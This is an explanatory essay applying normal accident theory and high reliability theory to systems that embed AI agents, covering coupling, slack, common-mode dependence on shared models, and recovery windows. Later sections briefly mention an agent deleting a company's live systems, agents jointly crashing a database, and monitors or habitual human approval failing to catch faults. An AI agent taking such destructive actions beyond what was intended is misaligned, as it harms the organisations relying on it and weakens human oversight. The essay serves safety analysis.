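# Tight coupling and interactive complexity in systems that embed AI agents

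## What normal accident theory says

Normal accident theory, which comes from the sociology of organizations, tries to explain why some technological systems fail badly even when competent people run them with care. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and published it as a book in 1984. He argued that a system will have a serious accident sooner or later if its parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and trouble spreads between them too fast for anyone to step in. Better training or equipment, on this view, will not remove the possibility. Perrow's main cases were reactors, chemical plants, aircraft and ships. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow (2001) suggests global financial markets and software failures as recent additions.

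### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's Unit 2 stopped, probably because water had leaked into the air lines that worked the valves of a purifying unit. Emergency pumps started, but two valves on their lines were shut, apparently since a routine test. The reactor's cooling water heated and expanded, the pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let steam out. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The control room had gained a lamp for that valve after an earlier failure, but, as Perrow explains in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the lamp showed only whether the valve had been commanded to close, not whether it had closed. No instrument measured the water level over the core. The *Backgrounder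 on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, explains that the vessel was always full in normal operation, so there had seemed no need for one. The operators relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank joined to the reactor, which was rising because steam forming in the core pushed water up into it. They concluded that the system was too full and cut back the emergency injection of water, as they had been trained to do. About a hundred alarms went off within minutes, and the computer's printout fell an hour and a half behind. Over half the core melted. The release of radioactivity was small and had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

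None of these faults was remarkable. In *Accidents, Normal* Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before, and argues that the operators would have easily handled any one of them by itself. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, lists six. The shut valves seem to have contributed little to the damage, though they distracted people from the problem they were trying to understand.

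The presidential commission on Three Mile Island put most of the blame on the operators. Perrow answers that they had to decide whether to cut the injection before they could know what kind of accident they were in. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same choice eighteen months earlier, and their core was not damaged, partly because the reactor was running at about nine percent of capacity. After the accident, the manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, sent out new instructions. These proved dangerous when another plant followed them some months later, and the experts went back to something close to the old ones.

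### Linear and complex interaction

Perrow divides interactions between parts into two kinds, linear and complex. An interaction is linear if it is part of the expected production sequence, or if it is unplanned but easy to see. For example, a crane operator who sees the hook give way above a boiler knows what will happen next. An interaction is complex if it is unplanned, or planned but so rare that people have forgotten it, and if operators also cannot see it or understand it at the time.

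The later edition of *Normal accidents* (Perrow, 1999) illustrates this with the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, a tanker that scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where a cargo tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft seal into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. The crew sprayed water on the fire, which spread the oil. The cargo tank and the engine room had no connection in the working of the ship and interacted only because they were close together.

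A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect each other in sequences that are unplanned, unfamiliar or not visible to operators at the time. *Accidents, Normal* lists signs of this complexity, including proximity, feedback loops, controls that affect one another, instruments that measure things only indirectly, and processes that people only partly understand. It also lists common-mode connections, in which one component serves several others, so its failure affects all of them at once. When engineers pipe waste heat from one stage of a chemical plant to another, they make use of the heat but also create a link through which problems can spread.

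Size and sophistication are weak guides to whether a system is interactively complex. Perrow classes the production of fighter aircraft as linear and a university as complex. He also treats the distinction as one of degree. Even in the most complex system, all but a few interactions are linear.

### Loose and tight coupling

Complexity explains why operators are puzzled by a fault, and coupling determines how long they have to work it out. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly forces changes in others, and there is little room for slack, delay or substitution. Slack is spare time, capacity or staff that lets a system absorb a fault before it spreads. A buffer is a store, queue or delay between two parts that keeps trouble in one from reaching the other at once.

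The most obvious sign of tight coupling is that processes cannot be delayed. A chemical reaction continues whether or not anyone is ready to deal with it. The steam generators in the Three Mile Island design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty in other manufacturers' designs. A university, by contrast, can postpone a decision or reverse a mistaken one.

In a tightly coupled system, the steps also have a fixed order and there is only one way to reach the goal. Factory bread has to rise before it bakes, and the reactor core at Three Mile Island stayed intact only as long as water covered it. A university is more loosely coupled. Students can take many of their courses in any order, and a student who learns nothing from the lectures can still learn the subject from a book.

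Tightly coupled systems have little slack, whereas loosely coupled ones can waste supplies, equipment and labour without much harm. In air traffic control, the slack is the distance between aircraft. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that ample separation lets controllers correct a mistake before it affects safety.

Finally, engineers must design the buffers and substitutes of a tightly coupled system beforehand. A nuclear plant's emergency coolant pumps were planned years earlier, whereas a school can find a substitute for an absent teacher that morning. Perrow allows for some improvisation even in tightly coupled systems. At Three Mile Island, the staff kept coolant circulating with two pumps that were not designed to cool a core. One soon failed, but the other ran for days. He thinks such chances are rare in tightly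 coupled systems but so common in loosely coupled ones that designers of loosely coupled systems often neglect quite obvious safety devices.

Loose coupling has a price too. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, had described something very like the Three Mile Island sequence in a report that reached the NRC in November 1977 and Babcock and Wilcox the following April. One of the manufacturer's own engineers, back from Davis-Besse, had warned against cutting the injection too early, and his memo was still stuck between departments when the accident came. These organizations had enough slack to absorb shocks, and they absorbed the warnings as well. Perrow nevertheless doubted that wiring some seventy plants, the regulator and the research laboratories tightly together would have helped, since the volume of signals would have drowned them all. (The two documents also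 sit a little awkwardly with his view that nobody could have foreseen the accident.)

### The two-by-two chart

Perrow plots the two properties on a chart with four cells. A dam is linear and tightly coupled, so engineers understand how it fails but cannot contain the failure once it starts. An assembly line is linear and loosely coupled, and a fault in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A university is complex and loosely coupled. Unexpected interactions happen there constantly, but some are welcome, and people have time to deal with the rest. A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled, and according to the theory, accidents are inevitable for systems in this cell.

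People can move a system on Perrow's chart. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow lanes were technically feasible. The tanker *Torrey Canyon* moved in the opposite direction. Its captain faced a five-day wait if he missed the tide at his Welsh port, so he took a short cut through the Scilly Islands to save about six hours. He met fishing boats while running at full speed, turned too late and spilled 100,000 tons of oil. In Perrow's view, production pressure used up slack and pushed the voyage towards the complex, tightly coupled cell. The voyage changed position because of how people used the ship, and a bank or a power company that hands decisions to software could do so in the same way.

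Perrow later narrowed the theory's scope. The computer date failures of 1 January 2000 stayed isolated from one another, and he concluded in *Accidents, Normal* that the world is less tightly coupled than many had thought. The theory fits single, hard-wired systems, such as one plant or one aircraft, and these may be only loosely coupled to each other.

### What makes an accident "normal"

Perrow uses "system accident" and "normal accident" to mean an accident caused by the unanticipated interaction of several failures. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow a path that the designers had anticipated. Failures can spread in both kinds. A dam collapse is a component failure accident because, although the damage spreads, engineers could have predicted its route.

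Component failure accidents are far more common than system accidents. Perrow counts several of the best-known disasters of the 1980s among them, including the Bhopal chemical leak, Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, because in each case people made large and avoidable mistakes. Bhopal killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, so the kind of accident can't be inferred from the scale of the harm. Anyone who wants to apply the theory to an AI incident has to show how the failures interacted, however great the damage was.

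The word "normal" is often misunderstood. It means that the possibility of such accidents is inherent in the system, however often they happen. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," Perrow writes. In 1981 he called normal accidents infrequent but far from rare, while in the book he calls them uncommon, even rare. Because he claims such accidents are inevitable but gives no rate, his theory is hard to test by counting years without one. The theory remains in dispute, and Dulac and colleagues are among those who find it too pessimistic.

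### Two awkward corollaries

If accidents come from interactions between parts, a safety device can contribute to them too, because it is also a part. Dulac and colleagues recount that at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an additional safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow describes a Ranger moon probe whose power supplies ran down before it arrived because a testing circuit, included as a safety device, had a short. The valve lamp at Three Mile Island was an improvement on having no lamp, but it also misled everyone in the room. An added safeguard therefore needs checking for what it might do to the rest of the system. These cases don't show that safety devices do more harm than good on balance, because when a device works there is no accident to report.

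The other corollary is that systems that are both tightly coupled and complex need conflicting forms of control. Tight coupling calls for centralized control, because events run quickly through fixed steps and only the top of the organization can see the whole system. Complexity calls for decentralized control, because only the people close to a small, unusual failure can work out what it means, and they need the freedom to depart from the manual. A dam can run on standing orders, and a university can leave most decisions to its departments. A nuclear plant needs both forms of control at once, and Perrow could find no way to provide both without a massive redesign that would reduce efficiency. He found that, in practice, risky systems erred on the side of centralization. One engineering argument for centralization, which he traces through the American space program, is that people near a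 disturbance cannot act fast enough or understand enough, so designers should give as many of their tasks as possible to machines.

### AI agents and the three questions

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through software or machines, with limited human approval. Ordinary automation has less discretion. At Three Mile Island, the control rods dropped into the core because a condition specified by a designer had been met. An agent in charge of a company's servers might meet an alert that no rule covers, choose a remedy and apply it before anyone has read the alert. In Perrow's terms, it takes the operator's place, close to the disturbance, and works at the speed of a machine. That could look like a way out of the control dilemma, but the agent could also be another poorly understood part that interacts with the rest of the system.

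Which of these it is depends on evidence about three things.

- Does the agent tighten coupling? It does if it removes a wait, a queue or a spare pair of hands that used to stand between one step and the next.
- Does it add interactive complexity? It does if it creates links between parts that nobody planned or that operators cannot see, for instance when many firms rely on the same model and so acquire a common-mode connection.
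- Does it shorten or lengthen recovery? The measure here is the recovery window, the time between the start of a fault and the point after which nobody can contain its harm. At Three Mile Island the window for saving the core intact was about two hours, after which fuel rods began to rupture.

An AI agent that passes work along without pause tightens coupling, but if it also detects a stuck valve in the first minute, the operators may have more time to respond than they had without it.

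## Whether complex, tightly coupled systems must fail

The best-known challenge to Perrow's claim that serious accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems came from three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1984 the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin began to study organizations that do hazardous work every day and have few accidents. They called these high reliability organizations, and their account of how these organizations avoid accidents became high reliability theory. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* lists nuclear power stations, electricity networks, air traffic control and aircraft carriers among the subjects they studied.

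### Organizations that rarely fail

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on aircraft carriers at sea as having the most extreme conditions and the least stable environment of any the team studied. Yet naval flying has become much less dangerous. The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to its own figures, quoted by Flight Safety Australia. These are totals rather than rates, so a smaller fleet or less flying could account for some of the fall.

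High reliability theorists credit such records to the way people organize the work. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) summarizes the features they point to, including technical expertise, stable processes, a high priority on safety and a habit of learning from problems. The psychologist Karl Weick and his colleagues later described five hallmarks. People in these organizations are preoccupied with failure, so they treat small errors as warnings. They are reluctant to accept simple explanations. They watch day-to-day operations closely, prepare to recover from errors as well as prevent them, and let the person with the most relevant experience decide.

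Two of the practices are directly relevant to Perrow's argument. He held that complex, tightly coupled systems need central and local control at once and cannot have both. A carrier has a strict chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking seaman can abort a landing. Carriers also use redundancy, with equipment and people backing each other up. At least three people share control over the setting of the arresting gear, which stops landing aircraft, and the air boss oversees them.

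Dulac and colleagues reply that these systems are neither interactively complex nor tightly coupled, so their good records support Perrow. Air traffic control depends on more than the distance between aircraft. Its designers divided the airspace into sectors and each flight into phases, and they strictly limited what passes between them. A carrier in peacetime, which is when the researchers went aboard, can delay a landing, divert an aircraft or cancel flying in bad weather. La Porte and a co-author also wrote that people in these organizations know almost everything technical about what they are doing. That leaves little room for interactions nobody could foresee. (The two sides may mean different things by stability. The deck of a carrier changes from minute to minute, while its technology has changed only a few times in about 75 years.)

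The seaman's authority to abort a landing also depends on slack. He can only move the aircraft into a safer state, and there is usually little other traffic nearby. Leveson and colleagues compare this with a busy airport, where pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. These pilots were right to avoid the danger ahead but could not see the whole system. Local authority is therefore a weaker safeguard where one person's decision quickly affects others.

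The researchers also picked organizations with good records and then looked for what they had in common. This method cannot show that the shared practices produced the records. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original studies covered subunits, such as flight operations, that may not represent the whole organization. Safety was also the main purpose of much of the subunits' work, whereas a company has to weigh safety against production and deadlines.

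Good practice can still make a large difference. Leveson and colleagues single out SUBSAFE, a US Navy program that protects submarines against flooding. In the 45 years before their article, no submarine was lost through a failure of hull integrity. But the program has one narrow goal and no competitors, and good habits can lapse quickly. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003) describes how the submarine *Greeneville* hit a Japanese fishing boat after crew members failed to question their commanding officer, although their jobs required them to. High reliability research gives good reason to think practices matter, but its main cases had slack built in, so they provide little evidence about systems without it.

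### Near misses with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of near misses involving US nuclear weapons. These weapons were a hard case for Perrow because he placed them among complex, tightly coupled systems, yet none had ever detonated by accident. Sagan searched their history for close calls and concluded that it fitted Perrow's theory better than its rival.

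The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) gives an example of this kind of event in *Machine Failing*. In 1979, missile warning computers falsely reported a major Soviet attack, and the United States began measures to retaliate. Someone had inserted data from a training tape just as a circuit in a ground station briefly failed. Either fault might have been easy to handle on its own, but it would have been hard to predict that they would coincide.

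Sagan also shared Perrow's worry that added safeguards, including backup systems, can backfire. This directly challenges the high reliability theorists, who count redundancy as a strength.

Leveson and colleagues admire Sagan's collection of near misses but doubt that it settles the dispute. The same near misses could be evidence of luck or of a robust system that caught its errors. Choosing between these readings requires knowing what stopped each event. A check designed for that type of error would count in favour of the high reliability theorists, while a chance observation by someone with no duty to look would count in favour of Perrow. Either way, the near misses show that unforeseen combinations of faults happen even in organizations that work hard to prevent them, but not that one must eventually end in catastrophe.

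### Reliability, safety and design

The engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues think both camps confuse reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, over time and under given conditions. A system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses. Neither property guarantees the other. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while poisoning the people around it, and reactors of the Chernobyl design had a calculated mean time between failures of 10,000 years.

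The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft, shows how reliable parts can produce an accident. As the craft descended, its legs unfolded and generated false signals, which engineers knew was normal. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still above the surface. The legs, software and engines all worked as specified, but the designers had not accounted for how the legs and software would interact. Redundancy would have been little help, because a second copy of the same software would also have shut down the engines.

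Leveson and colleagues also object to Perrow treating whole industries as tightly coupled, because engineers can usually control how strongly the parts of a design depend on one another. Perrow classes space missions as complex and tightly coupled, for instance, but spacecraft designers use conservative, loosely coupled designs. Three Mile Island also supports the objection. Its steam generators dried out quickly, while other manufacturers' plants relied on the same nuclear physics but left more time for recovery.

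In engineering terms, coupling is also one source of complexity. Each dependency between two parts lets one affect the other, so removing a dependency may reduce both coupling and complexity. Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow was too pessimistic partly because he considered redundancy the only way to make a system safer. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, simplify the design or fit an interlock that blocks a hazardous action. They can also limit the damage from an accident without predicting its cause, for example by equipping a ship with lifeboats.

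Accidents may be inevitable in a given design without being inevitable in every design that could do the job. Perrow's best reply is that simple, decoupled designs cost more. Leveson and colleagues agree that such designs are often less efficient, so much of the disagreement is about whether anyone will pay for them.

Organizations may sometimes give up little by keeping slack. Leveson and colleagues simulated NASA's program to return people to the Moon and found that trying to speed up development seriously harmed safety and, because it caused more rework, improved the schedule by less than two percent. The simulation covered only one program, but the result suggests that managers can overestimate what they gain by removing time. A safe design may also become unsafe, because organizations tend to drift towards states in which a small deviation can cause a disaster. Someone therefore has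 to keep checking that the slack the designers provided is still there.

### Whether anyone can test the theory

Leveson and colleagues find that industries' accident records don't match Perrow's chart well. If the chart predicted danger, complex and tightly coupled industries would have more accidents than others. But commercial aircraft are in the most dangerous cell and have a remarkably low accident rate, while mining is relatively low on the chart and has historically been very dangerous. They also cite oil refineries and chemical plants as accident-prone kinds of manufacturing, which is unfair to Perrow because chemical plants were one of his main cases.

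Leveson and colleagues themselves point out a deeper problem with such comparisons. Risk combines the likelihood of an event with its consequences, and the possible events differ between industries. Even a well-designed refinery contains enough energy to explode, while a badly coupled bakery will only ruin some bread. A fair test would compare systems that face the same hazard but differ in complexity or coupling.

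The sociologist Andrew Hopkins doubts that normal accident theory is precise enough to test fairly. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he argues that it covers only a very small category of accidents, that its ill-defined concepts leave its scope unclear, and that it is wrong in some crucial respects. *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (Hopkins, 2001) extends the dispute to the accident on which Perrow built the theory. In *Issues in safety science*, Hopkins goes further and says that the theory fails to explain any real accident. He also criticizes the rival theory of high reliability organizations, because he thinks nobody can identify such organizations well enough to test it.

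Perrow can accept that few disasters fit his theory, because he always held that component failure accidents were far more common than system accidents. That rarity makes the theory less useful but does not refute it. The complaint that his terms are vague is harder to answer. He distinguishes the two kinds of accident only by whether people had anticipated the sequence of events, and he gives no firm rule about which people count. His definition of an accident also requires damage to the system, so, as Leveson and colleagues point out, hundreds of people could die in an event that he would not count as an accident.

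Perrow partly conceded the problem in a footnote to his book. He admitted that he might have judged some systems loosely coupled because he knew they had few accidents, and wrote that there was "no way to avoid this possible circularity". He suggested that researchers use more rigorous concepts to test the scheme on systems he had not examined.

Frederick Wolf of Pacific Lutheran University tested Perrow's theory in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), where he notes that there had been very few tests since Perrow's book appeared. He quantified Perrow's ideas and examined how complexity was related to accidental releases at refineries. He used a parametric test, which assumes that the data follow a distribution of a known form.

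A companion paper, *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002), treats the availability of resources as an organizational factor associated with coupling. This makes sense if more resources mean more slack, such as spare staff, time and equipment. Across 70 US refineries between 1993 and 1997, Wolf found a statistically significant relationship between resource availability and reliability (p = .01). If the two were unrelated, a relationship at least this strong would appear by chance in about one sample in a hundred.

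This design answers two of the earlier objections. Refineries handle similar materials and face similar hazards, so comparing them is much fairer than comparing bakeries with reactors. Measuring a plant's complexity from its equipment, rather than inferring it from the accident record, also avoids Perrow's circularity.

Even so, this correlation cannot establish that complexity or scarce resources cause accidents. A more complex refinery may simply have more pipes and valves that can leak, and a well-funded one may also have better managers. The p-value measures how surprising the result would be if there were no relationship, not how large the effect is. A count of releases also does not separate system accidents from component failure accidents, since a single corroded pipe can release as much as an unusual chain of events. And a plant can have more accidents than its neighbour without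 a catastrophic one being inevitable. Wolf's studies suggest that complexity and slack are useful to measure, but they fall well short of showing that accidents are inevitable.

### Faults that someone already knew about

Ding accepts that both theories are useful but thinks their supporters start their analysis too late. They study how an organization operates a system after receiving it, but many decisions that matter for safety come much earlier. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which the concept stage accounted for 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions.

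Ding mainly criticizes the "waterfall" method of buying software, in which the customer sets the requirements and the contractor then designs, builds and tests the product, in that order. The people who will operate it usually first see it near the end. By then, he argues, confusing displays are already part of the design, developers have missed hazards that an operator might have spotted, and the faults that testers do find are too expensive to fix.

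The Patriot air defence system is Ding's clearest example. In 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Army investigators traced the failure to a software timing error that made the system lose precision when it ran for a long time. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they had not made the upgrade a priority because they doubted that operators would run the computer for so long without restarting it. Ding concludes that this was not a normal accident, even though the system was complex and tightly coupled. Better discipline in the battery would not have prevented it either, because the problem was that the soldiers and the software's developers had too little contact with each other.

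The Patriot's record in Iraq in 2003 is more mixed. Patriot units were involved in three friendly fire incidents, a quarter of the system's 12 engagements. In the first, a missile shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire, but training exercises had already shown that Patriot had trouble telling friends from enemies. In the third, which killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18C, several Patriot radars close together had followed the same aircraft, and their pulses had produced false missile tracks. Ding grants that this interaction was relatively unpredictable and fits normal accident theory best.

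Ding also examines the 1988 case in which the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to one reconstruction, the ship's computer automatically gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US aircraft that was landing far away. When the crew asked about the old number, they received information about the wrong aircraft. Although this looks like a typical complex interaction, he argues that developers should have foreseen the danger of changing track numbers automatically and at least added an alert.

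That reply makes it too easy to rule out system accidents. After an accident, investigators can usually describe something the designers should have thought of. But Perrow's theory concerns designers with limited time and knowledge, who don't anticipate everything they could have. The case against waterfall development remains strong where a specific warning existed, as at Dhahran, but is weaker where Ding has to argue that a better process would have produced one.

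The two accounts are also compatible. Ding acknowledges that poor development can leave a military with a complex, tightly coupled system. His one success story suggests that developers can preserve some ability to recover. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, an Air Force software team repaired a flight-planning tool within 12 hours by working directly with the people using it. But this was one mission, and planning software can tolerate an interruption that an air defence battery can't.

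### Three criteria for classifying an incident

Given this dispute, Perrow's vocabulary is more useful than his prediction, because an investigator can use the vocabulary to examine a particular incident without first deciding whether such accidents are inevitable. Three criteria follow from the arguments above.

| Criterion | Evidence to look for | What the answer helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
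| Was the interaction anticipated? | Design documents, test results and warnings that predate the incident | Whether it was a system accident or a component failure accident |
| Could operators see it? | What their displays and messages told them at the time | Whether interactive complexity kept them from understanding it |
| Was there time to act? | The recovery window, compared with the time needed to notice, diagnose and respond | Whether tight coupling kept them from containing it |

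For the first criterion, a warning should count only if someone responsible for the system had described the interaction clearly enough to act on it. A general remark that software can fail doesn't count, and neither does a hazard that looks obvious only afterwards. The warning need not have reached the operators. At Dhahran the developers knew the cause and had a fix, so the failure counts as a component failure regardless of what the soldiers knew. The F/A-18C shootdown, which followed false tracks, is a better candidate for a system accident.

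The second and third criteria need separate answers because people can understand a fault but have too little time to act, or have hours to spare and not know what is wrong. Three Mile Island was closer to the second situation. The first criterion gives a mixed result there because the engineers' warnings never reached the control room. Even Perrow's founding case is therefore partly a system accident and partly a failure to pass on a warning.

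The Polar Lander falls outside Perrow's definition of a system accident because no part of it failed. The criteria still apply, since they concern the interaction and do not require a broken component. The lander's designers had not anticipated the interaction, and once the software switched off the engines, nobody on Earth could have turned them back on in time.

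## How AI agents could remove slack or add it

Perrow wrote about plants in which people supervised machines. Several researchers have applied his theory to systems in which AI does some of the supervising, and most expect AI to make system accidents more likely. They base this mainly on how AI systems work and who runs them, and offer few measurements. Others expect AI to catch faults that people miss. Simple arithmetic can show which quantities the two sides disagree about, but it can't settle the disagreement.

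### Why AI might make system accidents likelier

The legal scholar Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many AI applications may be even more prone to system accidents than nuclear power or aviation. His first reason is opacity. Engineers cannot prove how a large neural network will behave or rehearse every situation it will meet. When it goes wrong, they may be unable to tell whether the cause was a faulty sensor, biased training data or an attack. Opacity also makes it hard to learn from near misses, because people may not know what one would look like. A system can therefore have a good record that gives little idea of how badly it could fail.

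Speed adds to the problem because AI systems in trading, computer security or war can carry out a wrong decision before a supervisor notices. Engineers can add monitors and automatic shut-offs, but Maas shares Perrow's worry that these extra parts can fail. He adds that people who trust them may take greater risks.

Maas expects human incentives to make matters worse. A developer with a release deadline has a reason not to report an anomaly that looks trivial. A company may keep quiet about an incident because the details would reveal how its system works. Competitors may rush out relatively untested systems even when they are committed to safety in principle. In the extreme case, opposing military systems could escalate a conflict before anyone could stop them. Maas, following the analyst Paul Scharre, calls this a "flash war".

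Maas also describes settings where the argument is weaker. A court that consults a biased algorithm still works slowly, so people have some chance of noticing the errors. Hospitals and transport companies have an interest in safety and may share lessons even when they compete. Maas supports his claims with analogies and past cases but gives no accident rates. He also calls such accidents inevitable, which is open to the same objections as Perrow's use of the word.

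Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, turned the theory into a checklist that engineers can apply before anything fails. In their account, whether someone intervenes in time depends on the delay between an AI system's output and its effect, how well operators can see the system's state, how attentive they are, and whether they can correct the problem. Automation tends to worsen several of these factors at once, since operators of a highly automated system become less attentive and lose practice.

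The checklist also rates coupling and complexity, and labels the most tightly coupled and complex systems "catastrophic". These ratings depend on judgement. Williams and Yampolskiy put the worst damage a robot vacuum cleaner could do at a few hundred dollars. They later added a footnote about a similar robot that got tangled in the hair of someone asleep on the floor, who needed paramedics.

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) add ease of access and incompleteness to Perrow's two dimensions. Few organizations can build a reactor, but anyone with basic programming skills can write an app for a voice assistant, so many more groups have to be careful. AI systems are incomplete because they work only up to a certain level of accuracy and may do worse in unfamiliar conditions. They ask, "Would we accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly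 only 80% of the time?" and answer that it might depend on what happens when it doesn't work.

Availability alone mostly leads to many small accidents. It makes a large accident more likely only if the separate systems affect one another or share a component. Bianchi and colleagues thought in 2023 that AI was not yet tightly coupled, because few systems passed one model's output to another. That judgement is now dated, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, published three years later, deals with agents that work across organizational boundaries.

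Complexity theory, which studies systems of many interacting parts, supports a similar concern. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) point to networks that depend on each other. A power cut can take down part of the internet, which can then cause further power cuts. They consider how connected an AI system is to other systems a central factor in the risk, and expect AI in closed settings to be less dangerous. Their claim is narrower than Maas's and easier to check, because an investigator can at least count connections.

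*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems, sorts 17 risks into seven categories. It draws on earlier research and two imagined settings, a smart electricity grid and a welfare administration. The risk closest to Perrow's theory is a lack of system-level safety, in which agents that are safe individually behave unsafely together. This can happen when agents interact in a way nobody anticipated, or when one of them does something unexpected along a known connection.

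Darius and colleagues use "strong coupling" to describe agents so close and so similar that they go along with each other's harmful behaviour, which is different from Perrow's tight coupling. Their taxonomy also counts too little communication as a risk. In experiments they cite, two agents that could not communicate chased each other instead of dividing up an area, and blocked each other in a narrow passage. So cutting every link between agents is not a reliable remedy. The scenarios show what could happen but not how often, and Darius and colleagues leave prevention to later work.

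### Where the slack goes

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the relevant interactions, not just general statements about complexity. The arguments above suggest four ways agents could change those interactions.

Agents can remove slack when they replace human steps that also worked as delays. Suppose a clerk retypes each order and a manager signs the batch on Monday. Nobody designed these steps as buffers, but they give people several days to notice a wrong order. An agent that fills in and submits the form removes those days. Bianchi and colleagues describe a similar loss in translation software. Older programs worked in separate stages, with checks that stopped errors from passing to the next stage. A single neural network now does the whole job without those checks.

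A human step can also remain in a procedure after it has stopped working as a check. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) takes its title from a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed in her study of the *Challenger* disaster. The term describes how a practice that breaks a safety norm comes to seem normal because people repeat it and nothing terrible happens. A reviewer who has approved a hundred of an agent's changes without trouble may only glance at the next one.

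An agent that forecasts demand and reschedules work every few minutes can remove slack by letting a company run with fewer idle servers and less empty warehouse space. Under a cost target, both count as waste. People have always given up safety margins to save time or money, as the captain of the *Torrey Canyon* did. An agent can do so continuously, in steps too small for anyone to recognize as a decision to accept more risk.

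Several agents may also exhaust a reserve that none of them would exhaust alone. Darius and colleagues cite a simulation in which agents built on 15 language models managed a shared resource. Only the most advanced models sustained it even partially, and the best survival rate was below 54 percent. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents.

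An agent with general access to tools can create connections that nobody planned. A conventional program uses the services its programmers wrote into it, whereas an agent with a browser, a command line and a set of passwords can connect any of the things it can reach. With 20 tools, there are 380 ordered sequences of two different tools and 6,840 of three. Most of these sequences are harmless, but no team will test them all.

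SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026) illustrates such a connection with an invented scenario. A company's database slows down, and one agent doubles its capacity. A second agent detects excess capacity and starts merging databases to save money, while a third sends more traffic through them. Within two minutes the database layer is down, although each agent has done what its designers intended. The agents can cause this failure without exchanging messages because they all change the same database.

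An article on AIhub objects to explaining failures like this by the "autonomous behavior" of agents. An agent can delete a company's live systems because people designed its training, gave it permission and put it into service. This is a good argument about responsibility, and it also suggests narrowing permissions as a remedy. But a list of permissions shows only which actions are possible, and the people who wrote it may still fail to anticipate a sequence of permitted actions.

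Finally, many agents may depend on one model or provider. Kolt and colleagues warn that a small defect in a foundation model, a large, general-purpose model on which companies build many products, can spread to all of those products. Failures that look unrelated may then have the same source. Suppose two checkers each miss one error in ten. If they err independently, both will miss only one in a hundred. If they run on the same model and have the same blind spots, both may miss the same one in ten, and the second checker would catch nothing that the first missed.

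People may also mistake agreement between similar systems for confirmation. In the welfare scenario that Darius and colleagues describe, one agency's system labels a claimant as high-risk, and another system with similar data and methods applies the same label, which then looks better supported than it is. A shared provider creates a simpler common-mode connection. If its service stops, every agent that depends on it stops too, whatever its job.

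### The recovery window

The argument about speed comes down to a race between the fault and the people or machines responding to it. They contain the harm only if

detection time + decision time + action time < recovery window.

This model assumes that the three steps happen in sequence, that the first action works, and that the response does not change the length of the window. At Three Mile Island, detection took nearly all of the window because the operators did not know the relief valve was open.

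The invented figures below, all in minutes, show how an agent can change the result.

| Arrangement | Detect | Decide | Act | Total | Window | Contained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People run the process and respond to faults | 12 | 10 | 5 | 27 | 30 | Yes |
| An agent speeds up the process and people respond | 12 | 10 | 5 | 27 | 10 | No |
| An agent also detects and acts, but a person must approve | 1 | 10 | 1 | 12 | 10 | No |
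| An agent detects, decides and acts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 | Yes |

In the second arrangement, people respond as well as before but fail because the process has become faster. In the third, human approval is the slowest part of the response. The company could require the person to approve within seconds, but they might then agree out of habit. Maas thinks this kind of habit contributed to the Patriot friendly fire incidents of 2003.

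The last arrangement is the fastest, but it contains the harm only if the agent diagnoses the fault correctly. An agent that relied on the same instruments as the operators at Three Mile Island could have cut back the emergency water within a minute, making the same mistake they did.
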